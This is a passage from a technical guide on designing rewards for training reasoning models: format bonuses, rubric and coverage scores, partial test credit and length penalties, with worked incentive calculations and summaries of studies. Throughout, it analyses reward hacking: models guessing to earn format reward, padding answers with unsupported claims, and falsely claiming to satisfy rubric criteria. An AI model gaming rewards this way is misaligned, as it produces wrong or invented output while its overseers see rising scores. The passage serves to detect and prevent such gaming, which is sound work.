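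Their main component gives 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. (The formula has no case for a correct answer in the wrong format, a gap that an outcome table would have revealed.) From this they subtract two penalties:

- **Early answer, weight 0.5.** A small language model measures how similar the thinking block is to phrases such as "the correct answer is". Above a threshold, the penalty equals the similarity.
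- **Broken structure, weight 0.3.** A fixed penalty applies if too many words come before the thinking tag.

Suppose a block that only states the answer has a similarity of 0.8. A blind guess then averages 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, compared with 0.25 without the penalty. A wrong answer with proper reasoning gets 0, so guessing without reasoning now scores worse on average than reasoning properly and getting the answer wrong.

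Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from each of two datasets. Each cell gives accuracy and then the share of responses that broke either rule:

| Model | Same dataset | Other health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 41%, 3% | 18%, 30% |
| Llama, trained without penalties | 41%, 11% | 20%, 32% |
| Llama, trained with penalties | 42%, 6% | 15%, 36% |
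| Qwen, untrained | 10%, 60% | 12%, 57% |
| Qwen, trained without penalties | 34%, 23% | 19%, 45% |
| Qwen, trained with penalties | 40%, 5% | 19%, 20% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, which broke the rules often to begin with. The results for Llama are mixed. On the familiar dataset, it broke the rules less often with the penalties than without them, but still more often than before training. On the other dataset, it broke them slightly more often, by about eight responses in 200. The violation rate uses the same checks as the penalties, so a model that found new wording for an early answer that the checks missed would appear to have improved.

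Fifteen people also compared responses from the penalised Llama model with those of the untrained one, giving 150 ratings. Tarek and Beheshti report that raters chose the penalised model more than five times as often, with a chi-square statistic of 13.36. These figures are inconsistent, because a preference that strong among 150 ratings would give a statistic of at least 27. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because it was with the untrained model.

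### Why gaming concentrates on hard problems

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, analyse a reward with three levels. A correct answer earns α, a wrong answer in valid format earns β, and anything else earns γ. They assume that an answer can count as correct only if its format is valid. If c is the chance of a correct answer and f the chance of valid format, the expected reward is

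γ + (α − β)c + (β − γ)f

Take rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, and a model that gets the format right 95% of the time:

| Chance of a correct answer | Expected reward from correctness | Expected reward from format | Format's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.095 | 12% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.095 | 51% |
| 1% | 0.009 | 0.095 | 91% |

The format bonus is a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, but on the hardest problem it makes up nearly all of the model's expected reward. Zhou and colleagues conclude that when a problem is hard and the format is easy, the model will tend towards whatever thinking makes valid format likely, whether or not it leads to a correct answer.

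A large share for format isn't enough to make gaming pay, however. If careful work and placeholder text are equally likely to end in valid format, the format reward cancels and the approach with the better chance of being right earns more. Gaming pays when careful work breaks the format more often, for instance because long reasoning runs out of tokens before the closing tag. A guess then has the higher expected reward when

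c(work) − c(guess) < (β − γ)/(α − β) × (f(guess) − f(work))

Suppose a guess always has valid format and a carefully worked answer has it 80% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer in valid format earns 0.1 and an answer in invalid format earns 0, careful work earns more on average than guessing when it is at least 2.3 percentage points more accurate. If the middle reward is 0.5 instead, careful work has to be more than 20 points more accurate. A model that solves a problem 15% of the time by working carefully and never by guessing should therefore work carefully under the first reward and guess under the second. If careful work solves the problem 80% of the time, the model should work carefully under both.

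Group-relative training makes format gaming worse. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight answers contain no correct answer. Rewards within those groups can differ only because of format, and dividing by the standard deviation gives even a tiny format bonus the same weight as a large one.

Making the reward for a well-formatted wrong answer negative doesn't by itself prevent format gaming because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, only the gaps between the reward levels matter. Rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 0, −0.9 and −1. In Logic-RL, a well-formatted wrong answer totals −0.5, but a malformed response probably totals −3, so the well-formatted one still earns 2.5 points more. With these rewards, careful work in the example above would have to be about 14 percentage points more accurate than guessing.

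They also derive a reward that removes the bias towards format on hard problems. It divides the correctness part by the share of correct rollouts and the format part by the share with valid format. If one rollout in 16 is correct, that rollout gets 0.9 × 16 = 14.4 for correctness. If eight are correct, each gets 1.8, for the same total of 14.4. Correctness therefore counts as much on hard problems as on easy ones, provided that at least one rollout succeeds. If none does, the model can again earn reward only for format. The paper's experiments train models by weighted fine-tuning, so they don't test this reward.

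### The same reward gaps with opposite results

Some developers give format as much weight as a correct answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward weighted the two equally if both components ran from 0 to 1. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 1 for thinking and answer tags in the required structure. After the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME.

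In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) got very different results with smaller base models. They compared a reward that gave 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one with a version that also gave −1 to any response without the required format, such as a boxed answer. With the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

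Adding 1 to every total in Zeng and colleagues' penalised version gives 2 for a correct answer in valid format, 1 for a wrong answer in valid format and 0 for a malformed response. Tang and colleagues' reward gives the same totals, except perhaps for a correct answer in broken format. The size of the format reward therefore can't explain why one run succeeded and the other collapsed.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the harm to lost exploration. Many base models can't follow the format at first, so the penalty discourages correct attempts. This explanation fits Llama but not Qwen, which already used the format. The hard-problem calculation would predict Qwen's shorter reasoning if short responses were more likely to end with a box, though the experiment doesn't test that.

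Tang and colleagues started with a much larger model and relatively easy problems, so their groups probably contained a correct answer more often. The details of the format also mattered when they compared two format rules on a 104-billion-parameter model. Under one rule, responses kept getting longer while the reward stayed flat, but under the other the model learned to stop properly.

### Training on format alone

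Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, rewarded only format, not correctness. The reward is 1 if SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, can parse the response's mathematical format, and 0 otherwise. In the first 15 training steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved as much with this reward as with one for correct answers, and those steps brought over 85% of the total gain. After that, the format-only model barely improved.

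They also tested a reward that adds a length score to the format score. The length score rises from 0 to 1 as a response approaches half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response in the wrong format can earn no more than 0 in total. These are average accuracies on three sets of maths problems:

| Model | Before training | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
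| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1% | 43.1% | 41.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2% | 64.5% | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B, with extra maths training | 18.7% | 38.7% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3% | 13.1% | 13.2% | 13.7% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6% | 32.9% | 27.7% | 31.8% |

The format-only reward achieved 77% to 91% of the gain from the correctness reward on the Qwen models, but only 59% on Llama and 44% on Mathstral. Adding the length score raised accuracy by about five points on both Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which put that Qwen model 3.8 points ahead of the one trained on correctness. More than half of that lead comes from solving two more problems on the 30-problem AIME. The length score also made gaming possible, and some responses repeated phrases.

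The small open experiment, which rewarded Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct only for answer tags using 100 grade-school maths problems, found almost the reverse. The format score rose from 0.438 to 1.000 while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 after 20 steps, so most of the loss came while the model was learning the format. Once nearly every response had the tags, the reward gave the model almost no signal to recover accuracy.

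The way each experiment measured accuracy explains part of the difference. Xin and colleagues' grading program had to extract an answer before marking it, so a model could gain accuracy just by making its answers easier to extract. On MATH-500, valid format rose from 87.3% to 96.3% under the format-only reward, and accuracy rose by almost as much, from 61.7% to 70.1%. The small experiment graded the last number in the response, with or without tags, so adding tags to a right answer couldn't improve the score.

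Another run in the small experiment shows how much answer extraction can affect measured accuracy. The reward was accuracy, but the program read answers only from inside the tags. Measured accuracy rose from 0.100 to 0.270, while correct formatting rose from 0.417 to 0.890. The share of well-formatted responses that were right rose only from 24% to 30%. If that share had stayed at 24%, better formatting alone would have raised measured accuracy to about 0.21, accounting for roughly two thirds of the apparent gain.

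Extraction can't explain why accuracy collapsed, though. The difference between the models probably matters more. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had trained heavily on mathematics, and before any reinforcement learning it could solve 94% of the MATH-500 problems in at least one of 64 attempts. A reward for presentation could draw on that ability. The small experiment used a general model with half a billion parameters, which had much less of it, and Xin and colleagues expect limited gains when the base model is weak.

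The tasks also differed in what earned the format score. A mathematics parser requires text that at least looks like mathematics, while answer tags earn the score with any number inside them. The prompt in the small experiment included an example with 42 between the tags, and a model that copied it would have earned the full format reward on every problem.

The collapse happened in one run, which shows that a format-only reward can destroy a model's ability, but not how often it does. Adding correctness to the reward prevented the collapse in the same setup. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325 and valid format from 0.390 to 0.838.

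### Choosing a format reward

The simplest option is to give no format score and have the verifier read answers only from the required place. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) gives 1 for an exact match inside the answer tags and 0 for everything else. With a suitable prompt, the base model produced well-formed responses often enough to learn the format quickly from this reward alone. The developers say more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could leave room for hacking.

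Under this reward, a wrong answer earns nothing for its tags. In the three-level analysis, the gap between β and γ is 0, so guessing can't make up for lower accuracy through better formatting. A correct answer without tags gets the same reward as a wrong one. The model may still skip its reasoning on questions that are easy to guess, because the reward doesn't require any.

Like a strict gate, this option needs a model that already uses the format fairly often, because otherwise few groups contain a response that gets any reward.

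A small format bonus makes more sense for a model that rarely uses the format, because it gives the model something to learn from even when every answer is wrong. The bonus should be small compared with the difference in reward between right and wrong answers, so that careful work doesn't have to be much more accurate than a guess to earn more reward. Starting with easy problems also helps, since more groups then contain a correct answer. Putting the opening thinking tag in the prompt may make the bonus unnecessary.

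A gate makes the most sense when the format has to do more than mark the answer, as with Xie and colleagues' rule that every tag appears once and in order. With a bonus, a model could still break some tags and make up the loss with other rewards. But a gate works best once the model mostly follows the format, and Llama's collapse under the −1 penalty shows the risk of being strict too early. A gate can also give 0 to wrong answers that pass it, so the model gets no reward for format alone on problems it can't solve.

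A designer can also remove the bonus once the model has learned the format. By then, nearly every response has valid tags, so removing the bonus has no effect on most prompts. The bonus still affects training on hard prompts where long reasoning sometimes breaks the format, and on those prompts it encourages guessing.

None of these studies tested removing the bonus partway through training, but the small experiment shows how format could deteriorate without it. When the reward counted only accuracy and the verifier accepted the right number anywhere in the response, the valid-format rate fell from 0.390 to 0.062. When the verifier read only the answer tags, the rate rose to 0.890, still without any format score. A designer who plans to drop the bonus should first check that the verifier accepts answers only in the required format.

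## Scoring completeness, partial success and length

Designers use "completeness" for three things. For a long written answer, it usually means coverage, the share of relevant points the answer includes. For a program, it can mean the share of tests it passes. Under a token limit, a response is complete if it ends before the limit. Each score can rank a worse failure above a milder one. A coverage score can rank an invented fact above an omission, test credit can rank a useless program above a nearly correct one, and a penalty for running out of tokens can rank a hasty guess above an unfinished solution.

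### The price of one more claim

A long answer contains many factual claims, and the model can state each one or leave it out. Suppose a supported claim earns b, an unsupported claim costs c and an omitted claim earns nothing. By the break-even formula for abstention, applied to one claim instead of a whole answer, stating a claim that has probability p of being supported earns more on average when

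p > c / (b + c)

With b = c = 1, the threshold is 0.5.

Now suppose the designer adds a coverage bonus of d for every point the answer mentions, true or not. Like a format bonus that only answers can earn, it lowers the threshold, here to

p > (c − d) / (b + c)

With b = c = 1 and d = 0.5, that is 0.25.

Suppose a model writing a biography could make thirty claims. Ten have a 90% chance of being true, ten have a 40% chance and ten have a 30% chance. At a threshold of 0.5, the model does best to state only the first ten, of which about nine are true. At 0.25, it does best to state all thirty, of which about 16 are true and 14 false. The coverage bonus therefore adds about seven true claims and thirteen false ones.

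A designer who wants to keep both the bonus and a threshold of t can raise the penalty to c = (tb + d)/(1 − t), which is 2 in this example. Giving the bonus only for supported claims is safer, and lowers the threshold only to 0.4.

### Precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write long factual answers. A program called VeriScore uses language models to split each answer into claims and compare the claims with web search results. If it finds T claims, of which F are supported, a well-formed answer earns

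R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × relevance

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail but counts only supported claims. Relevance is 1 if a language model rates the answer above the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. A malformed answer scores −1.

Adding a claim raises the expected value of the precision term, F/(T + 1), only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the term's current value. The designer never chooses this threshold, which is 0.73 when 30 of 40 claims are supported. If the logarithm in the detail term is natural, that term lowers the threshold to about 0.72 at λ = 0.01 and 0.65 at λ = 0.1.

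These are the results, averaged over six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
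| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Chen and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for precision will give much shorter answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. But in their comparison, the precision-only model made more supported claims than before. The 1 in the denominator may have helped, since one true claim scores only 0.5 while fifty score 0.98.

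Rewarding precision alone made answers less relevant. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law. Safe, general facts like these raise precision. Adding the detail score without the relevance score made the problem worse.

With relevance in the reward, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 added about 15 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones per answer. About 71% of the net added claims were therefore supported, so this detail score led to much less invention than a bonus for any claim, whether or not it was supported, would have. But the win rate fell below 50%. The weights may explain the drop, since going from 29 to 44 supported claims adds about 0.04 to the reward, while losing nine percentage points of win rate subtracts about 0.009.

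Chen and colleagues trained their main model with λ = 0, so the detail score had no effect on its training. The model still made 23% more supported claims than the untrained model. Language models did all the checking, in training and in evaluation, and no human validated the results.

### Rubric points

Rubrics put an explicit price on omissions and errors. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or science question and label each one by importance. In one version of the reward, a judge model marks each criterion as satisfied or not, and the response earns the weighted share that it satisfies. The weights give these prices, before division by the rubric's total weight:

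| What the response does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Omits an essential point | 1.0 |
| Makes an error listed as a pitfall | 0.9 |
| Omits an important point | 0.7 |
| Omits an optional point | 0.3 |

One listed error lowers the score as much as three optional omissions and less than one essential omission. If including a point risks a listed error, an optional point is worth including when the risk is below one third, and an important point when it is below 78%. An essential point is worth including even if the error is certain. An error that no criterion mentions doesn't lower the score, so c and the threshold are both 0 for claims that risk only such errors.

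One of the sample questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 mEq (a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150, because rapid correction is risky. The seven criteria have a total weight of 5.3. By my reading of them, a response that shows the calculation but recommends the dangerous full dose would score higher than one that gives the right dose and nothing else. A strict judge would give them 0.32 and 0.19, and a lenient judge would give them 0.51 and 0.36.

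On HealthBench, a medical benchmark written by physicians, removing the pitfall criteria from training left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model is poor at predicting the errors that matter. HealthBench may also detect such errors poorly, because it too gives most of its weight to what a response includes.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured that imbalance at 76% of the weight on HealthBench and 90.2% in their training rubrics, where criteria about errors and unwanted content had only 8.6%. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions with a strong judge, then had three leading models compare its answers with the untrained model's. When given the rubric, the three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but without it they preferred the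 untrained model's on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 and factual correctness fell by 0.85.

The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. The claim-level arithmetic predicts this when most errors carry no penalty, although Mahmoud and colleagues describe their evidence for the cause as correlational.

The judge can also give credit for points that the answer doesn't cover. Across four training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues found 53,447 cases in which the training judge accepted a criterion and all three stronger models rejected it. In 36% of them, the criterion required several things and the response supplied only some. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric without giving the required derivation. The judge could still give such responses high scores.

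Putting more weight on errors failed when Ryu, Kim and colleagues tried it on medical questions (*Eat Your Precision*, 2026). They did better with a reward that combines coverage R and precision P in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is low if either is low. Precision here is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Average length | Win rate against untrained model |
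|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, more weight on error criteria | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| F1 of coverage and precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Reweighting can only strengthen existing criteria, whereas the precision score applies to every sentence. A plain average of coverage and precision gave even higher precision (55.3%) but only 26.2% coverage, because gains in one could offset losses in the other.

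F1 is still lenient toward doubtful claims. If every good sentence covers one equally weighted point, adding a sentence raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being good is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.4, for example, adding a sentence with a 25% chance of being good raises the expected F1. The rule does discourage padding, since a sentence that adds nothing lowers precision.

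Some designers use a gate so that coverage can't compensate for a serious failure. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives 0 to a response that fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), a single confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trains forecasting agents and scores their work in segments. A segment with a fabricated fact earns −1, and one without any fatal error earns its rubric score. If rubric scores run from 0 to 1 and a segment would earn 0.6, including a claim that would add 0.1 raises the expected reward only if the risk that the claim is fabricated is below about 6%.

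A gate this strict suits short passages better than long ones. An answer with thirty independent claims, each 98% likely to be true, has only a 55% chance of containing no error, so the model can raise its expected reward by making fewer claims. Once a passage contains one fabrication, a second doesn't lower the reward any further. Scoring segments separately limits both problems.

### An equal average of answer and reasoning

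A completeness score can also apply to the reasoning. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *CEDAR-GRPO*, trained four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on abductive reasoning, which means inferring the best explanation from incomplete evidence. Their reward is

R = (correctness + coverage + direction) / 3

A fixed check scores the answer 0 or 1. A judge model lists the details in the question and scores coverage as the share of them that the reasoning addresses. It also gives direction a score of 1 if the reasoning moves from the evidence to an explanation, 0 if it assumes an explanation and works backwards, and 0.5 if it mixes the two.

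| Answer | Coverage | Direction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong answer with exemplary reasoning receives twice the reward of a correct answer with no reasoning. Correctness would need more than twice the weight of each reasoning score to satisfy the dominance condition.

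All four models were more accurate on all 11 unfamiliar tasks than the same models trained on correctness alone, by 2.7 points on average. Salimi and colleagues also tested rewards that averaged correctness with only one of the reasoning scores, which means a wrong answer can at most tie with a correct one. On Qwen3-4B, average accuracy was 49.9% with correctness alone, 50.3% and 50.2% with one reasoning score, and 52.1% with both. Of these rewards, only the one with both scores has the inversion.

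This is most likely because these reasoning scores are hard to raise without work that also helps find the answer. Coverage counts only details that the question supplies, so invented facts don't increase it. Salimi and colleagues also chose scores that were harder to raise by padding and hedging than the alternatives they screened. They didn't try a larger weight on correctness, so the inversion may still have hurt performance.

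Fixed checks graded most of the final answers, so the accuracy gains don't depend on the judge model. The evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker, because the same kind of judge produced both the reward and the measurements. In one model, a measure of uncertain language rose from 0.87 to 1.37. Salimi and colleagues interpret the rise as honest acknowledgement of doubt, but a count of hedging phrases can't show whether the doubt was justified.

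### Credit for passing some of the tests

If a program must pass every test to receive the correctness reward, many groups of rollouts contain only failures, and the model learns nothing from them. Rewarding the share of tests passed would give a program that passes 12 of 20 tests a higher score than one that passes 3.

*Magistral* reports proportional credit as an unsuccessful approach. Mistral tried it with a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 training steps. The training program discarded a third as much data as it did with all-or-nothing credit, but the resulting model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and its responses grew longer more slowly.

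Mistral's explanation is that partial credit may send a false signal in favour of incorrect solutions. If the right output is "NO" in half of a problem's tests, a program that always prints "NO" earns half the credit, while an otherwise correct program with an output formatting error may fail every test. Mistral adds that proportional scores are more sensitive to minor inconsistencies between implementations, which could make the training batches less meaningful.

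The false signal matters most on hard problems. Suppose a genuine attempt passes every test with probability s and otherwise passes none. Under proportional credit, it earns more on average than the program that prints "NO", which passes half the tests, only if s is above 0.5. If full success earns 1 and partial success earns 0.2 times the share of tests passed, s only has to exceed 0.1. This smaller partial score would still separate the failures from each other, but Mistral compared only proportional credit and no partial credit.

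The slower growth in length could account for some of the lost accuracy, since Mistral found elsewhere that reward rose with the logarithm of response length. The loss is small and comes from a single comparison, so it is a reason to be cautious about partial credit but not to reject it in general.

### Running out of tokens

In *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models to give shorter answers. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a response that exceeded the length limit −1. They chose the negative score because about 10% of responses in early experiments had become abnormally long through repetition, and they considered this repetition worse than a wrong answer.

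The rule gives the same penalty to a repetitive loop and to a sound solution that needs another thousand tokens. Suppose careful work on a hard problem ends in a correct answer (reward 1) 40% of the time, a wrong answer (reward 0) 25% of the time and a cut-off response (reward −1) 35% of the time. Its average reward is 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05. A hasty guess that is right 10% of the time and never runs out of tokens averages 0.10, so the rule favours guessing even though careful work is right four times as often.

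GRPO can then reinforce the guesses directly. In a group of two wrong answers and two cut-off responses, the mean is −0.5, and the wrong answers get an advantage of +1. Tan and colleagues noticed this in their experiments and capped the advantage of every wrong answer at 0. They also raised the advantage of correct answers when it was negative. The cap stops GRPO from reinforcing guesses directly, but the cut-off responses still have an advantage of −1. Making them less likely leaves more probability for all other responses, including guesses.

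The whole method, which also penalises redundant checking and long correct answers, made a 7-billion-parameter model's responses 39% shorter than before training. Only 0.1% exceeded the limit, compared with 10.7% under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy over four maths benchmarks was almost the same as with ordinary GRPO, 71.1% against 71.3%, but it was two to three points lower on the two hardest. This drop would be expected if the model gave up long work too early, but it amounts to less than one problem on each test.

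*DAPO* (2025), a widely copied open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduces the penalty gradually. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. From 16,384 tokens, the response loses an amount that grows steadily from 0 to 1 at the limit of 20,480. The table assumes that a cut-off response contains no answer the verifier accepts, and it leaves out Tan and colleagues' separate adjustment for the length of correct answers:

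| Response | Tan and colleagues | *DAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, well within the limit | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, halfway through the penalty range | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong, well within the limit | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong, halfway through the penalty range | 0 | −1.5 |
| Cut off at the limit | −1 | −2 |

Both rewards rank a quick wrong answer above an unfinished attempt. In *DAPO* the difference between those two scores is half the difference between a right and a wrong answer, while in Tan and colleagues' reward the two differences are equal. Under *DAPO*'s reward, careful work in the example above averages −0.55 and the guess −0.80, so careful work scores higher, provided its finished answers stay below 16,384 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning-plus may remove the incentive to guess by giving an unfinished response the same score as a long wrong answer.

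The gradual penalty also keeps a correct solution from losing its whole reward by running one token too long, which can happen with a hard limit alone. *DAPO* argues that punishing cut-off responses adds noise, because sound reasoning gets a bad score just for its length. It first left those responses out of the update, which raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30% to 36%. After one further change brought the score to 38%, the gradual penalty raised it to 41%. *DAPO* added the changes one after another, so these gains may depend on the order. The gradual penalty's three-point gain is about one AIME problem.

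Neither technique helped when *VL Norm* (2025) tested them by training a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown, a number puzzle, with the rest of the same recipe. Leaving out the cut-off responses produced the longest answers, probably because running over the limit was no longer penalized. The gradual penalty, applied over a range of 2,048 tokens, produced the shortest, and the paper concludes that this limited exploration and performance. Models quickly learn to be brief, as the GDPO experiments on length also showed, so even a gradual penalty can stop a model from trying longer solutions before it has learned to use them.

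A designer can also raise the limit as the model improves. During training, Mistral raised the length at which *Magistral*'s penalty begins from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then to 32,000 so that responses would keep growing. This takes more computation, but fewer sound solutions are penalized for length.

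## Testing the reward and the trained model

A designer can find many of the faults described so far by scoring about a dozen hand-written responses before training. Others appear only in the training logs, or when the designer scores the trained model with a rule that wasn't used in training.

### Scoring hand-written responses

An outcome table worked out by hand describes the reward the designer meant to build, but the code may compute a different one. The projects that reuse Logic-RL's reward, for example, treat "I don't know" differently because of a few lines of parsing code. The designer should write one response for each row of the table and run the real scoring function on it, with the same extractor and length limit as in training.

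For the Treaty of Tordesillas question, the set would include 1494 in the answer box, 1494 in a sentence with no box, a boxed 1500, "I don't know" with and without the box, and a response that stops halfway through its reasoning. It would also include known exploits, such as a boxed "1492 or 1494", or a boxed 1500 after a thinking block that contains only filler. If each response differs from another in just one respect, a surprising score can be traced to a single rule.

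Two or three people who haven't seen the weights then rank the same responses. People struggle to give consistent scores, but they can often easily tell which of two responses is better. Twelve responses make 66 pairs, and the designer can ignore any pair the rankers disagree on. If the rankers all prefer one response in a pair but the code gives the other a higher total, the reward has an inversion.

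This method comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks for rewards and applied them to 19 publications on training driving software by reinforcement learning, ten of which they examined closely. To check the ordering, they compared a trip in which the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both totals for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total.

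### Indifference points

A reward can rank every outcome correctly and still make some gaps far too small. Knox and colleagues measure the gaps with three outcomes: a bad one A, a middling one B and a good one C. They look for the probability p at which B for certain earns the same as a gamble that gives C with probability p and A otherwise:

p = (R_B − R_A) / (R_C − R_A)

This is the break-even formula for abstention, with any middling outcome in place of "I don't know".

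For a car, A is a crash, B is staying parked and C is a safe arrival. Suppose these earn −4, 0 and 1. Then p is 0.8, so four safe arrivals and one crash earn the same total reward as staying parked. On a 10-kilometre route, that is one crash per 45 kilometres if the crash happens halfway.

Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the nine rewards and compared it with rough estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still be rated acceptable. The comparison isn't fair for one of the nine, which was for a racing video game. The two rewards that had ranked the crash below staying parked therefore failed this check.

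For a reasoning model, a useful version of the question is how many tidy wrong answers are worth one tidy correct one. The count has to start from the lowest total, because adding a constant to every total changes nothing under GRPO. It equals 1/p when A is a malformed response, B a tidy wrong answer and C a tidy correct one:

| Reward | Tidy wrong answers worth one correct answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and format weighted equally | 2 |
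| Logic-RL, if a malformed response totals −3 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy 0.7, format 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrong answers of 3,702 tokens or more | 4 |
| Magistral, one language | 5.5 |
| Accuracy 1, format 0.1 | 11 |

Equal weights give the same average reward to a model that always produces well-formed wrong answers and to one that is right half the time and writes malformed text the other half. Most users would want the second model. The designer can also ask the people who ranked the responses how often the second model would have to be right before they preferred it, and compare their answer with p.

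A car facing a severe crash penalty may learn never to move, just as a model facing a high error penalty may learn to abstain on everything. To avoid this, Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a low penalty and raising it to its intended value as the driving improves. The intended value still depends on how much risk people accept, not on how well the car drives at the start of training.

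### What to log during training

The average total reward can rise while the model's accuracy falls. Suppose the weights are 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for format, and valid format rises from 40% to 100% while accuracy falls from 30% to 10%. The average total still rises from 0.33 to 0.37. Similarly, the model in the small open experiment that rewarded only format got a perfect format score but almost no correct answers.

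The training program should therefore log each component of the reward separately, along with the share of responses that are correct, wrong, abstained, unparseable and cut off. It should also split these figures by whether the prompt's group contains any correct answer, because an average over all groups could hide the cause of a collapse like the one in Wang's household-task agents.

The most useful figures for groups without a correct answer are their share of all groups and the average advantage of each kind of response. If short guesses have a positive average advantage in these groups, the model is learning to give up on hard prompts. If abstentions have a positive average advantage and these groups are becoming more common, the model may be heading for the abstention trap.

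When a designer finds an odd habit in the logs, Knox and colleagues recommend a direct test. The designer takes a real response that shows the habit, edits it as little as possible to remove the habit, and scores both versions. For example, if a response lists three dates, the designer deletes the two wrong ones. If the original scores higher, the reward probably encourages listing several dates.

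### Rescoring saved rollouts

If the training program saves every component score, the designer can try other weights without running the model again. For two rollouts of the same prompt with component scores rₖ and sₖ, the difference between their totals is

Σ wₖ(rₖ − sₖ)

The ranking of the two responses flips when this sum changes sign. With the penalty of 0.001 per token from the earlier example, a wrong answer of 500 tokens ranks above a correct one of 5,000 until the gap between their weighted correctness scores exceeds 4.5. Repeating this calculation for a few thousand saved groups shows how many pairs each new set of weights would reorder, and reading some of those pairs shows whether the change is an improvement. The designer should also recompute the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel a change in the weights.

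Rescoring can't show how a model trained with the new weights would behave, because the saved rollouts come from a model trained with the old ones. If that model had already stopped abstaining, the saved groups contain no abstentions, and a higher reward for abstaining appears to have no effect. This is less of a problem with rollouts from the first few steps, and hand-written responses can stand in for the missing outcomes. But saved rollouts can't reproduce a feedback loop like the one in Wang's experiment, where failures led to more failures.

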